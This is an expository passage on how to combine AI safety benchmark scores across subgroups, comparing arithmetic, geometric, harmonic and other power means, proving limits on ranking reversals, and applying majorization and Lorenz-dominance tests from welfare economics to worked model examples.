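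The second step uses the inequality between the arithmetic and geometric means. The two terms in the bracket have the product $ab$, so their sum is at least $2\sqrt{ab}$. The proof works for any subgroup weights. Moslehian (2013), in *Operator Kantorovich Type Inequality*, credits Mond and Pečarić with a much more general form from around 1993, known as an additive version of the Kantorovich inequality. (Kantorovich's own inequality, from 1948, limits the ratio of the two means instead of their difference.)

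The limit also applies to pairs of models. Suppose X has the higher arithmetic mean and Y has the higher harmonic mean. Y's arithmetic mean is at least as high as its harmonic mean, so Y's arithmetic mean lies between X's harmonic and arithmetic means. The models' arithmetic means therefore differ by less than X's two means do. So the arithmetic and harmonic means can rank two models differently only if the models' arithmetic means differ by less than $(\sqrt{b} - \sqrt{a})^2$. The same limit applies to reversals between the arithmetic and geometric means, because the geometric mean is never below the harmonic mean.

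The table gives the limit when the highest score is 1.

| Lowest score | Largest gap a reversal can overturn (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0025 |
| 0.95 | 0.064 |
| 0.90 | 0.26 |
| 0.80 | 1.1 |
| 0.60 | 5.1 |
| 0.30 | 20.5 |

For a model that scores at least 0.95 in every subgroup, the limit of 0.064 points amounts to one extra failure in about 1,560 prompts, so the choice among the three means hardly matters. Reversals can still happen, and there may be quite a few on a leaderboard with many nearly tied models, but only between models whose arithmetic means are almost equal.

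The argument uses only X's scores, so $a$ and $b$ can be the lowest and highest scores of whichever model leads on the arithmetic mean. If that model leads the runner-up by more than the limit, it stays first under all three means, whatever the other models' subgroup scores are. Model A's scores run from 0.60 to 0.99, which gives a limit of 4.9 points. It leads B by only 0.7 points, so it does not meet this condition.

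The limit doesn't apply when models are ranked by their lowest subgroup score. A model with one score of 0.95 and many scores of 1 has an arithmetic mean close to 1. A model that scores 0.951 in every subgroup would rank above it, even though its arithmetic mean is almost 0.05 lower.

### Finding the exponent where two models tie

Varying the exponent $p$ continuously shows the exact value at which two models change order, and how close that value is to the exponent of the mean the evaluator plans to use.

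One way to find a crossing is to compute both models' power means at a few exponents and narrow the interval in which the lead changes. B leads A at $p = 0$ and A leads B at $p = 1$, so they cross between those exponents. At $p = 0.5$, A's mean is 0.849 and B's is 0.847, so the crossing is below 0.5. Halving the interval further puts it near 0.33. The same search puts the crossing of A and C near −0.33 and that of B and C near −0.9. These three crossings give the order of the models at every exponent.

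| Exponent $p$ | Order | Named mean in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.33 | A, B, C | Arithmetic |
| −0.33 to 0.33 | B, A, C | Geometric |
| −0.9 to −0.33 | B, C, A | None |
| Below −0.9 | C, B, A | Harmonic |

None of the three named means produces the order B, C, A. The table also shows that the harmonic ranking is fragile, because the harmonic mean's exponent, −1, is only just past the point where C overtakes B. If B had handled one more prompt safely in the third subgroup, its harmonic mean would be 0.834 and it would rank first, ahead of C. A's place below C is more secure because those two swap places at an exponent far from −1.

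The variance approximation gives a starting guess for the search. Setting the two approximate means equal and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx 1 - \frac{m_X - m_Y}{\dfrac{v_X}{2m_X} - \dfrac{v_Y}{2m_Y}}.$$

This gives 0.23, −0.53 and −1.13 for the three pairs. All three estimates are too low, again because the formula understates the penalty for a low outlier.

### How many times two models can change places

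A search like this could miss crossings if two models changed places twice between neighboring exponents, but the models' scores limit how many crossings there can be.

At any exponent other than zero, two models tie when the sums of the $p$th powers of their scores are equal. For A and B, this means that

$$f(p) = 2(0.99^p) - 2(0.95^p) - 0.66^p + 0.60^p = 0.$$

The terms of $f$ are in order from the highest score to the lowest, with a plus sign for A's scores and a minus sign for B's. By Descartes' rule of signs, a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes when listed in order of exponent. *Gårding's Theorem for Posynomials* (2026) includes a proof that the rule still holds when the exponents are any real numbers. That version applies to $f$ because substituting $t = e^p$ turns each $x^p = e^{p \ln x}$ into $t^{\ln x}$.

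The terms of $f$ have signs plus, minus, minus, plus. The sign changes twice, so $f$ has at most two zeros. One is always at $p = 0$, where every power equals 1 and the sums are equal whatever the scores. (If the geometric means are also equal, this zero counts twice.) So A and B can cross at most once, and they do so near $p = 0.33$.

The rule follows from Rolle's theorem. The derivative of a smooth function has a zero between any two zeros of the function, so $f$ can have at most one more zero than its derivative. Dividing $f$ by $0.97^p$ doesn't affect its zeros. Differentiating the result multiplies each coefficient by $\ln(x/0.97)$, which is positive for scores above 0.97 and negative for scores below. The signs below 0.97 all flip, and the pattern becomes plus, plus, plus, minus, which has one fewer sign change. Dividing by $0.63^p$ and differentiating again makes all four signs positive.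 A sum of positive terms has no zeros, so the function one step earlier has at most one and $f$ has at most two.

The number of sign changes depends on how the two models' scores interleave, but this count can allow more crossings than are possible. For example, if one model's sorted scores are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 and another's are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70, the signs change five times, which would allow four crossings. No crossing is possible, however, because the first model is ahead at every position.

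*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) uses a sharper rule, due to Jameson, which counts sign changes in a running total. The evaluator goes down the combined list of scores from highest to lowest, adding 1 for each of the first model's scores and subtracting 1 for each of the second's. The models cross at most as many times as this total changes sign. With equal weights, the evaluator can get the same count by sorting both lists, subtracting one from the other position by position, and counting the sign changes in the differences. A minus B gives 0.04, 0.04 and −0.06, which is one sign change, so A and B cross at most once. The same is true of A and C and of B and C, so the table of exponents is complete.

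With $n$ subgroups there are $n$ differences, so two models can change places at most $n - 1$ times, and Pardeshi and colleagues show that some pairs reach this maximum. With unequal weights, the maximum roughly doubles. Pardeshi and colleagues were studying how to infer the exponent a policymaker implicitly uses from the policymaker's past choices. Because two options can change places only a limited number of times, each choice rules out ranges of $p$, and the number of choices needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. By the same reasoning, an evaluator who judges by a power mean and considers B the safest of the three models must be using an exponent between about −0.9 and 0.33.

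If the differences between two models' sorted scores change sign only once, an evaluator needs to compute only the arithmetic and harmonic means. A model that scores higher on both also scores higher on every power mean between them, including the geometric mean. With two or more sign changes, a mean between them can reverse the order. Suppose one model has scores of 0.99, 0.41 and 0.11, and another has 0.70, 0.70 and 0.10. The first is ahead on the arithmetic mean, by 0.503 to 0.500, and on the harmonic mean, by 0.239 to 0.233, but behind on the geometric mean, by 0.355 to 0.366.

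### When no reversal is possible

If one model scores at least as high as another in every subgroup, no power mean ranks it lower, because a power mean never falls when a score rises. This holds for any subgroup weights, as long as both models get the same ones.

With equal weights, one model scores at least as high as another under every power mean if its sorted scores are at least as high at every position, because the means ignore which subgroup each score came from. A model with scores of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.75 therefore beats one with 0.80, 0.70 and 0.90 under every power mean, despite being 15 points behind in the third subgroup. Unequal weights can reverse this ranking. If the third subgroup had 80% of the weight and the others 10% each, the second model would lead on the arithmetic mean by 0.87 to 0.78.

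Neither condition holds for any pair of A, B and C, and the ranking of each pair reverses at some exponent. But an evaluator who will never use an exponent above 1 can rule out reversals in more cases by comparing the sums of the models' lowest scores. Economists use a similar test for incomes. Atkinson (1970) showed in *On the measurement of inequality* that two income distributions with the same average can be ranked without specifying the exact welfare function only if their Lorenz curves, which plot the share of total income going to the poorest part of the population, do not cross.

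## Testing for dominance with majorization and Schur-concavity

Atkinson's comparison of incomes starts with the poorest group and adds richer groups one at a time. An evaluator can do the same with safety scores by comparing the models' lowest scores, then the sums of their two lowest, then the sums of their three lowest, and so on. If one model's total is at least as high as another's at every step, no power mean with an exponent of 1 or less ranks that model lower. The same is true of many averages outside the power-mean family.

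### Moving score from a strong subgroup to a weak one

Model A is tested on three subgroups of 100 prompts each and fails 1, 1 and 40 of them. Suppose retraining makes it fail nine more prompts in the first subgroup and nine fewer in the third. Its scores change from 0.99, 0.99 and 0.60 to 0.90, 0.99 and 0.69. It still fails 42 prompts in total, but its scores are closer together.

Economists call this step a Pigou-Dalton transfer, or a Robin Hood transfer. It moves an amount from a higher score to a lower one. *The measurement of welfare change* (Bossert and Dutta, 2018) limits the amount to half the gap, so that the lower score never overtakes the higher one. A second transfer of 0.09, from the second subgroup to the third, gives 0.90, 0.90 and 0.78. From here on, model D has these scores and replaces the weak model D of the min-max example.

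One list of scores *majorizes* another if a series of such transfers, or a reordering, turns the first list into the second. A's scores therefore majorize D's. Majorization requires the two lists to have equal totals, and the majorizing list is more spread out unless both contain the same scores.

Looking for a series of transfers is awkward, but partial sums give the same answer. Write $x_{(1)} \le \dots \le x_{(n)}$ for the scores in rising order. By the definition that Arnold (2007), in *Majorization*, uses, $x$ majorizes $y$ if their totals are equal and

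$$x_{(1)} + \dots + x_{(k)} \;\le\; y_{(1)} + \dots + y_{(k)} \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n-1.$$

The partial sums are 0.60, 1.59 and 2.58 for A and 0.78, 1.68 and 2.58 for D, so A majorizes D. *Stochastic Orders in Welfare Economics* (Le Breton, 1991) traces the link between transfers and partial sums to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, and notes that economists rediscovered the link in 1973.

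Transfers imply the inequalities because taking from a higher score to raise a lower one never reduces the sum of the $k$ lowest. To prove the converse, we construct the transfers. We sort both lists in rising order and treat the less spread-out list as the target. We then find a position where the other list is below its target and the next position up where it is above, with exact matches in between, and move the smaller of the shortfall and the excess from the higher position to the lower. Each transfer brings at least one more position to its target, so $n - 1$ transfers are always enough, and going from A to D takes two.

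Majorization leaves many pairs of lists with equal totals unordered. For example, if model E scores 0.60, 0.90 and 0.90 and model F scores 0.70, 0.70 and 1.00, both lists total 2.40 and have the same variance. E's lowest score is lower than F's (0.60 against 0.70), but its two lowest scores have a higher sum (1.50 against 1.40), so neither list majorizes the other.

### Schur-concave and Schur-convex functions

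Issai Schur introduced the corresponding property of functions in 1923. Whenever $x$ majorizes $y$, a *Schur-convex* function $f$ of the scores satisfies $f(x) \ge f(y)$, and a *Schur-concave* one satisfies $f(x) \le f(y)$. At a fixed total, a Schur-concave average never rises when the scores become more spread out, and a *strictly* Schur-concave average always falls.

Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026), in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal*, treat Schur-concavity as a minimal requirement for any objective meant to promote equity. If Alice has no more than Bob, taking from Alice to give to Bob must not improve the result. They study how to share out resources that arrive over time, without knowing what will arrive next. They prove that a simple policy, which always favors the eligible recipients who have the least so far, has the best worst-case guarantee for every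 objective of this kind, so nobody has to choose the objective first. An evaluator comparing models can similarly hope for a verdict that holds for a whole class of averages.

Schur-concave functions include the lowest score, the sum of the $k$ lowest scores, and any concave function that ignores the order of the subgroups. Despite the name, a Schur-concave function doesn't have to be concave. Some common summaries are neither Schur-concave nor Schur-convex. The median is one, because a transfer can raise or lower it. Moving 0.15 from F's best subgroup to one of the others raises F's median from 0.70 to 0.85, while moving 0.10 from one of E's strong subgroups to its weak one lowers E's median from 0.90 to 0.80. Another is the number of subgroups in which a model scores above some pass mark, because a transfer can lift a weak subgroup above the mark or pull a strong one below it.

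### The derivative test

Checking every pair of lists is impossible, but for smooth functions there is a test that uses derivatives, the Schur-Ostrowski criterion. A function with continuous partial derivatives that ignores the order of the subgroups is Schur-concave exactly when

$$(x_i - x_j)\left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right) \le 0$$

for every pair of subgroups and every list of scores. With $\ge$ in place of $\le$, the function is Schur-convex. *Hunter's positivity theorem and random vector norms* (2024) gives the Schur-convex form and adds that the expression is zero only when $x_i = x_j$. That condition fits only the strict version, because for the arithmetic mean the expression is zero everywhere.

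To see why the criterion works, move a small amount $t$ from subgroup $j$ to a lower-scoring subgroup $i$. The average changes by about

$$t \left( \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right),$$

and a Schur-concave average must not fall, so the lower subgroup's derivative has to be at least as large as the higher one's. A large transfer is just a run of small ones. In the language of effective weights, an average is Schur-concave exactly when the weaker of two subgroups never has the smaller effective weight.

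The power mean's derivative is $\frac{1}{n}(x_i / M_p)^{p-1}$. Putting this into the criterion gives a positive factor times

$$(x_i - x_j)\left( x_i^{\,p-1} - x_j^{\,p-1} \right).$$

When $p$ is below 1, $x^{p-1}$ falls as $x$ rises, so the two brackets have opposite signs whenever the scores differ. The power mean is then strictly Schur-concave. When $p$ is above 1, the brackets have the same sign and the power mean is strictly Schur-convex. At $p = 1$, the second bracket is always zero, so the arithmetic mean is both Schur-concave and Schur-convex. Spread has no effect on it. (On failure rates, where lower is better, a suitable mean has to be Schur-convex instead.)

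Models A and D show all three cases, because they have the same total.

| Mean | Exponent | A | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2 | **0.879** | 0.862 |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| Geometric | 0 | 0.838 | **0.858** |
| Harmonic | −1 | 0.814 | **0.856** |

The quadratic mean would be an odd choice for safety scores, since it favors the model with the 40 failures in one subgroup.

### The theorem behind the test

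Majorization requires equal totals, which real models rarely have, so it would settle few comparisons. Without that requirement, model X *dominates* model Y if, for every $k$ from 1 to $n$, the sum of X's $k$ lowest scores is at least the sum of Y's $k$ lowest. At $k = 1$, this compares the models' lowest subgroup scores, and at $k = n$, their arithmetic means.

Economists call this relation generalized Lorenz dominance, because it means that one generalized Lorenz curve never falls below another. As Bossert and Dutta describe, the curve plots the running total of the $k$ lowest incomes against $k$. Mathematicians call the relation weak majorization, and their wording can mislead readers because the better model is the one that is supermajorized. If X dominates Y, then in the terms of Hasani and Vali (2007), in *Linear Maps which Preserve or Strongly Preserve Weak Majorization*, X "is weakly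 supermajorized by" Y.

X dominates Y exactly when every increasing Schur-concave function ranks X at least as high as Y, where "increasing" means that the function never falls when a score rises. Bossert and Dutta describe how economists arrived at this theorem. Atkinson and Kolm laid the groundwork around 1970, and Dasgupta, Sen and Starrett proved the version for equal averages in 1973. Shorrocks in 1983 and Kakwani in 1984 independently extended it to unequal averages. Le Breton points out that Marshall and Olkin's 1979 textbook on majorization already had a direct proof of a closely related theorem for sums of the same increasing concave function applied to each income.

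One direction of the proof uses the fact that the sum of the $k$ lowest scores is itself an increasing Schur-concave function. If every such function is at least as large for X as for Y, then so is each of these sums, and X dominates Y.

For the other direction, suppose that X dominates Y. Raise Y's highest score until Y's total equals X's. This changes none of Y's partial sums except the last, so X's partial sums are still at least as large, and the raised list majorizes X's scores. A Schur-concave function therefore ranks X at least as high as the raised list, and an increasing function ranks the raised list at least as high as Y. For D and B, this means raising one of B's scores from 0.95 to 0.97, which brings its total from 2.56 to 2.58, and then making transfers until the list matches D's. (The raised score can end up above 1, which no real safety score can, but the power means are defined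 there too.)

### Running the test

The evaluator sorts each model's scores from lowest to highest and adds them up one at a time.

| Model | Scores from lowest to highest | Lowest | Two lowest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.60 | 1.59 | 2.58 |
| B | 0.66, 0.95, 0.95 | 0.66 | 1.61 | 2.56 |
| C | 0.83, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 2.49 |
| D | 0.78, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.68 | 2.58 |

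None of A, B and C dominates another. C has the highest minimum score and the highest sum of its two lowest scores, but the smallest total. B compares with A in the same way. Dominance was impossible for any of these pairs because the arithmetic and harmonic means, which are both increasing and Schur-concave, rank each pair in opposite orders.

D dominates both A and B. An evaluator can therefore drop A and B before choosing a mean, as long as the choice will be one of the three or another power mean with an exponent of at most 1. Comparing the sorted scores position by position would not have shown this, because D's best score (0.90) is below A's (0.99) and B's (0.95).

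However, if D had failed just one more prompt in any subgroup, its total would be 2.57 and A would have the higher arithmetic mean. The test would then no longer rank either model above the other, although D would still be ahead on the geometric and harmonic means.

Two shortcuts save work when there are many subgroups. First, if one model has the higher lowest score and the other has the higher arithmetic mean, neither dominates. Second, if X's sorted scores are higher than Y's from the lowest position up to some point and lower from there on, X dominates exactly when its arithmetic mean is at least as high as Y's. This is because X's lead in the partial sums grows and then shrinks, so it is smallest at either the first sum or the last. The comparisons of D with A and with B both follow this pattern.

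C and D are the only models that no other model in the comparison dominates, so choosing between them still requires choosing a mean. *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) describes a similar set as "Lorenz-efficient" and searches it for rankings that are fair to both users and items. It uses generalized Gini functions, which give fixed weights to positions in the sorted list of scores, with the largest weight on the lowest score. These functions are also increasing and Schur-concave, so the theorem covers them. For example, weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 give D 0.840, C 0.830, B 0.805 and A 0.795, which puts D ahead of A and B, as the theorem requires.

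### What the test leaves open

All three means are increasing and Schur-concave on safety scores, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over another. It identifies the pairs of models that all three must rank the same way. Le Breton calls the transfer principle "very weak" because it only requires an average to respond in the right direction when score moves from a higher subgroup to a lower one. It doesn't specify how strongly the average should respond, which has to be decided separately.

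Le Breton and Trannoy proved in 1987 that, for two or more experts whose rankings all respect transfers, no rule for merging those rankings into a single ranking of the same kind can meet all three of the following conditions. The rule must follow the experts when they are unanimous, order any two distributions using only the experts' views of those two, and not let one expert decide everything.

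Somewhat stronger assumptions order more pairs. Neither E (0.60, 0.90, 0.90) nor F (0.70, 0.70, 1.00) dominates the other, but two transfers turn E into F. The first moves 0.10 from one of the strong subgroups to the weakest, giving 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The second moves 0.10 from the middle subgroup to the strongest, which widens the gap between them. Someone who thinks that evening out low scores matters more than evening out high ones will judge F better. Le Breton reports that in 1987 Foster and Shorrocks based a finer test on double transfers of roughly this sort. Every power mean with an exponent below 1 ranks F above E. For example, the harmonic mean is 0.778 for F and 0.771 for E.

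Brady (2011), in *Inequalities and higher order convexity*, studies a general problem that covers both tests. Applied to two models' scores, the problem is to find when the sum of $f$ over one model's scores is at least the sum of $f$ over the other's, for every function $f$ whose $k$th derivative is never negative. For $k = 2$, the answer is majorization. For $k = 3$, it covers pairs such as E and F, which have the same mean and variance. However, no finer test of this kind could order A, B and C, because the ranking of each pair reverses at some exponent below 1.

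### When neither model dominates

The three means can rank two models the same way even when neither model dominates the other. Without dominance, the theorem guarantees only that some increasing Schur-concave function puts the two models in the opposite order, and that function may be one that nobody intends to use.

Suppose one model scores 0.50, 0.90 and 0.90 on three subgroups, and another scores 0.51, 0.60 and 0.60. The first is 0.30 ahead in two subgroups and 0.01 behind in the other.

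| Scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.90, 0.90 | **0.767** | **0.740** | **0.711** | 0.50 |
| 0.51, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.570 | 0.568 | 0.567 | **0.51** |

The first model scores clearly higher than the second on all three means. It doesn't dominate, because the second model's lowest score is higher, and ranking by the lowest score alone is also an increasing Schur-concave rule. Among the power means, the second model ranks higher only when the exponent is below about −12.2.

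C and D are a less extreme case. D's lowest score is below C's (0.78 versus 0.83), so D doesn't dominate C. But D has the higher arithmetic mean (0.860 versus 0.830), geometric mean (0.858 versus 0.830) and harmonic mean (0.856 versus 0.830), and C overtakes it only when the power-mean exponent falls below about −13.7. D is therefore the best of the four models on all three means, although the dominance test alone could not establish this. When the test finds no order, it makes sense to compute the means.

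### Subgroups that count differently

Sorting the scores removes the information about which subgroup each came from, so the test treats a score of 0.60 on violent crimes the same as a score of 0.60 on privacy. Le Breton calls the corresponding assumption about people, that they are all identical, very demanding, since families differ in size and individuals in age and health. For safety scores, the assumption is reasonable only if the evaluator would weight all the subgroups equally anyway.

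With unequal weights, a model can pass the test and still have the lower arithmetic mean, as in the earlier example that gave one subgroup 80% of the weight. Measuring position in the sorted list by cumulative weight instead of by number of subgroups fixes this. The corrected test sorts each model's subgroups from lowest score to highest, keeping each subgroup's weight with its score. For any share $q$ of the total weight, it adds up weight times score over the lowest-scoring subgroups that make up that share, splitting a subgroup if necessary. X dominates Y if X's sum is at least as large as Y's for every $q$ between 0 and 1. Le Breton states the theorem in a form that covers this case for averages built from an increasing concave function of each score, which include all weighted power means with exponents up to 1.

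The sums form a line with a kink wherever one subgroup ends and the next begins, so to compare two models we only need to check the kinks in both lines. Suppose the third subgroup has half the weight and the other two have a quarter each. The lines for all four models then have a kink at one half.

| Model | Lowest-scoring half of the weight | All the weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.300 | 0.795 |
| B | 0.330 | 0.805 |
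| C | 0.415 | 0.830 |
| D | 0.390 | 0.840 |

C now dominates B, and B dominates A, although the unweighted test ordered none of these pairs. The extra weight on the third subgroup removes A's advantage in the total. C and D are still unordered.

This version of majorization requires both models to have the same subgroups and weights. *Sherman's inequality and its converse for strongly convex functions* (2019) covers Sherman's broader version, where the two lists of scores can differ in length and weights. Models tested on different numbers of subgroups could then be compared mathematically, but the prompts behind their scores might still not be comparable.

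### The scale on which a transfer is equal

The transfer at the start of this section took 0.09 from one subgroup and gave 0.09 to another, and the test treats those two amounts as equal. A good argument for this is that when every subgroup has the same number of prompts, an equal-points transfer leaves the total number of failures unchanged. In percentage terms, however, the gain was larger than the loss, since A's third subgroup gained 15% while its first lost only 9%.

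Economists and engineers have both debated whether to measure fairness in absolute or relative terms. Tsang and Shehadeh (2022), in *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures*, note that there is no consensus and that the choice often depends on context and subjective judgment.

Majorization can be redefined for either view by applying it to transformed scores. A function is *Schur-geometrically convex* if it never falls when the logarithms of the scores become more spread out at a fixed total. It is *Schur-harmonically convex* if the same is true of their reciprocals. The concave versions never rise. Yang (2022), in *Recurrence relations of coefficients involving hypergeometric function with an application*, gives a single criterion for all of these, with a number $m$ that sets the scale. Ordinary scores correspond to $m = 1$, logarithms to $m =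 0$ and reciprocals to $m = -1$. The convex version requires

$$(x_i - x_j)\left( x_i^{\,1-m}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - x_j^{\,1-m}\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} \right) \ge 0,$$

and the concave version requires the opposite sign. For the power mean, the left side is a positive factor times

$$(x_i - x_j)\left( x_i^{\,p-m} - x_j^{\,p-m} \right).$$

The power mean with exponent $p$ is therefore concave in this sense when $p \le m$, convex when $p \ge m$, and unaffected by spread when $p = m$. On the logarithmic scale, the geometric mean doesn't change with spread, while the arithmetic mean is Schur-geometrically convex, so it increases as the logarithms spread out. On the reciprocal scale, the harmonic mean doesn't change, and the other two increase.

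For example, suppose A's third score rises from 0.60 to 0.72 and its second score falls by an equal amount, measured separately on each scale.

| Scale of the transfer | New scores | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer (model A) | 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.860 | 0.838 | 0.814 |
| Equal points | 0.99, 0.87, 0.72 | 0.860 | 0.853 | 0.845 |
| Equal percentages | 0.99, 0.825, 0.72 | 0.845 | 0.838 | 0.831 |
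| Equal reciprocals | 0.99, 0.776, 0.72 | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.814 |

In the third row, the weak score is multiplied by 1.2 and the strong one is divided by 1.2. The geometric mean stays at 0.838, the arithmetic mean falls and the harmonic mean rises. So whether the geometric mean penalizes uneven scores depends on whether the evaluator defines an even exchange by equal amounts or by equal ratios.

The dominance test also works on these scales. On the logarithmic scale, adding the lowest logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the lowest scores. *On the sum of squared logarithms inequality and related inequalities* (2014) uses the term "logarithmic majorization" for the resulting dominance relation.

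| Model | Lowest | Product of two lowest | Product of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.594 | 0.588 |
| B | 0.660 | 0.627 | 0.596 |
| C | 0.830 | 0.689 | 0.572 |
| D | 0.780 | 0.702 | 0.632 |

B now dominates A, which it didn't on the ordinary scale, so every power mean with an exponent of 0 or less ranks B at least as high as A. This agrees with the crossing found earlier near an exponent of 0.33. On the reciprocal scale, where a smaller sum is better, the running sums are 1.67, 2.68 and 3.69 for A, 1.52, 2.57 and 3.62 for B, and 1.20, 2.41 and 3.61 for C. C dominates B and B dominates A, so the harmonic mean and every power mean with a lower exponent rank the models in the order C, B, A.

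Each change of scale lets the test rank more pairs of models because the result has to hold for fewer means. The logarithmic test guarantees nothing about the arithmetic mean, and the reciprocal test guarantees nothing about the arithmetic or geometric mean. Before using either test, an evaluator needs a reason from outside majorization theory to rule out the means it doesn't cover.

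## Averaging safety scores or failure rates

Many benchmarks, including AILuminate, publish failure rates. Averaging these instead of safety scores doesn't change the ranking under the arithmetic mean, because the average failure rate is always 1 minus the average safety score. Under the geometric or harmonic mean, averaging failure rates instead can move a model from last place to first.

### The same responses counted as failures

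The table averages the failure rates of the four models. Lower is better, and the best value in each column is in bold.

| Model | Failure rates | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01, 0.01, 0.40 | **0.140** | **0.034** | **0.015** |
| B | 0.05, 0.05, 0.34 | 0.147 | 0.095 | 0.070 |
| C | 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.170 |
| D | 0.10, 0.10, 0.22 | **0.140** | 0.130 | 0.122 |

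The harmonic mean ranked A last on safety scores, but both it and the geometric mean rank A first by a wide margin on failure rates. A's 40 failures in the third subgroup carry little weight in either mean. Even if A failed all 100 prompts there, its geometric mean would be 0.046, less than half of B's.

If a model's failure rate is zero in any one subgroup, the geometric mean of its failure rates is also zero, which is a perfect score. A model with failure rates of 0, 0.5 and 0.5 would therefore rank ahead of a model that fails one prompt in a hundred in every subgroup.

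This happens because the geometric and harmonic means give the most effective weight to the lowest number in the list, which belongs to the weakest subgroup when the numbers are safety scores but to the strongest when they are failure rates. A's third subgroup has 1.2% of the effective weight under the geometric mean of failure rates and 0.03% under the harmonic mean.

Majorization compares how spread out two sets of results are, and it gives the same answer for safety scores and failure rates, because moving 0.09 of safety score between two subgroups also moves 0.09 of failure rate between them. Lower failure rates are better, so an average that penalizes uneven results must be Schur-convex, which for a power mean requires an exponent of at least 1. This rules out the geometric and harmonic means of failure rates, which both rank A ahead of D even though D dominates A.

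Environmental economists have made this mistake with real data. Sheriff and Maguire (2013), in *Ranking Distributions of Environmental Outcomes Across Population Groups*, criticize studies that replace income with pollution or health risk in Atkinson's inequality index, which is built on a power mean with an exponent below 1. The formula then implies either that more pollution is an improvement, or that less pollution is an improvement but spreading it more evenly makes society worse off.

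Some of those studies tried to turn the harm into a good by taking its reciprocal. In safety tests, the reciprocal of the failure rate is the number of prompts per failure, which is 100, 100 and 2.5 for model A. The arithmetic mean is 67.5 for A, 14.3 for B and 5.9 for C. A ranks first again, as expected, because the arithmetic mean of the reciprocals is 1 divided by the harmonic mean of the failure rates. Sheriff and Maguire show that unevenness stops being an advantage only when the reciprocals are averaged using a power mean with an exponent of −1 or less.

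### The root mean square of failure rates

Their own remedy is to keep the harm as it is and use an exponent above 1. With an exponent of 2, this gives the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sqrt{\frac{f_1^2 + \dots + f_n^2}{n}},$$

where $f_i$ is the failure rate in subgroup $i$. It is 0.231 for A, 0.200 for B, 0.170 for C and 0.151 for D, so the models rank D, C, B, A, as they do under the harmonic mean of safety scores.

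A smaller exponent penalizes spread less. Sheriff and Maguire used an exponent of 1.25 to assess a US rule on formaldehyde, a chemical that pressed-wood products release into indoor air. Without the rule, the average risk of eye irritation was 5.42 cases per 1,000 people, and the power mean was 7.06. Someone as averse to unequal risk as this exponent implies would accept a 30% higher average risk if everyone bore the same risk.

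The root mean square of failure rates and the harmonic mean of safety scores can rank models differently. Suppose model X has safety scores of 0.20 and 0.80 and model Y has 0.38 in both subgroups. The root mean square of the failure rates is 0.583 for X and 0.620 for Y, so X ranks higher. The harmonic mean of the safety scores is 0.32 for X and 0.38 for Y, so Y ranks higher.

Pairs of models that the two methods rank differently are easy to find. A root mean square failure rate of 0.583 makes X equivalent to a model that scores 0.417 in every subgroup, while the harmonic mean of its scores makes it equivalent to one that scores 0.32 in every subgroup. Any model with equal scores between 0.32 and 0.417 therefore ranks above X by the harmonic mean and below X by the root mean square. More generally, if two averages both return the common score when all scores are equal, they can rank every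 pair of models the same way only if they give the same value for every list of scores.

The harmonic mean is harsher on model X, giving its weak subgroup 16 times the effective weight of its strong one, compared with 4 times under the root mean square. The root mean square is harsher on model A, giving its third subgroup 40 times the weight of its first, compared with 2.7 times under the harmonic mean. As a safety score $x$ falls, its weight grows at a proportional rate of $2/x$ under the harmonic mean and $1/(1-x)$ under the root mean square. These rates are equal at $x = 2/3$, and the harmonic mean's weight grows faster only below that score.

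The choice between averaging safety scores and averaging failure rates makes a large difference for models that do well in every subgroup. Suppose one model has safety scores of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.95, and another has 0.98 throughout. The first leads by 0.27 percentage points on the arithmetic mean of safety scores, and it still leads on the geometric and harmonic means. But the second ranks higher on the root mean square of failure rates, with 0.020 against 0.029 for the first.

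*Comparing Distributions of Environmental Outcomes for Regulatory Environmental Justice Analysis* explains the weak effect on the safety side by comparing inequality in clean air, or in the chance of not dying from cancer, to income inequality among billionaires whose wealth differs by a few dollars. The index is so close to zero that it can round to zero, although the differences in harm may be serious.

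There is also an objection to using ratios of failure rates. Sheriff and Maguire (2020), in *Health Risk, Inequality Indexes, and Environmental Justice*, discuss an example from the risk analyst Cox, in which a ratio-based measure treats mortality risks of 0.001 and 0.0002 as being as unequal as risks of 1 and 0.2. They find that unsatisfactory. This objection seems right for mortality, since the second case means certain death for half the people. For safety tests, it depends on how serious the failures are, because a tenfold difference between two tiny failure rates may matter a lot if each failure is catastrophic.

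### Attainments and shortfalls

Health economists have argued for two decades about the same choice: whether to describe a population by its attainments (how healthy people are) or by its shortfalls from full health. *On the Consistent Measurement of Attainment and Shortfall Inequality* (Lambert and Zheng, 2010) traces the discussion to a 2002 comparison of Australia and Sweden by Clarke and colleagues, who found that inequality in attainments need not mirror inequality in shortfalls. *Can a single indicator measure both attainment and shortfall inequality?* (Erreygers, 2009) calls the classical measures one-sided and constructs two that work for both attainments and shortfalls, one related to the Gini index and the other to the coefficient of variation.

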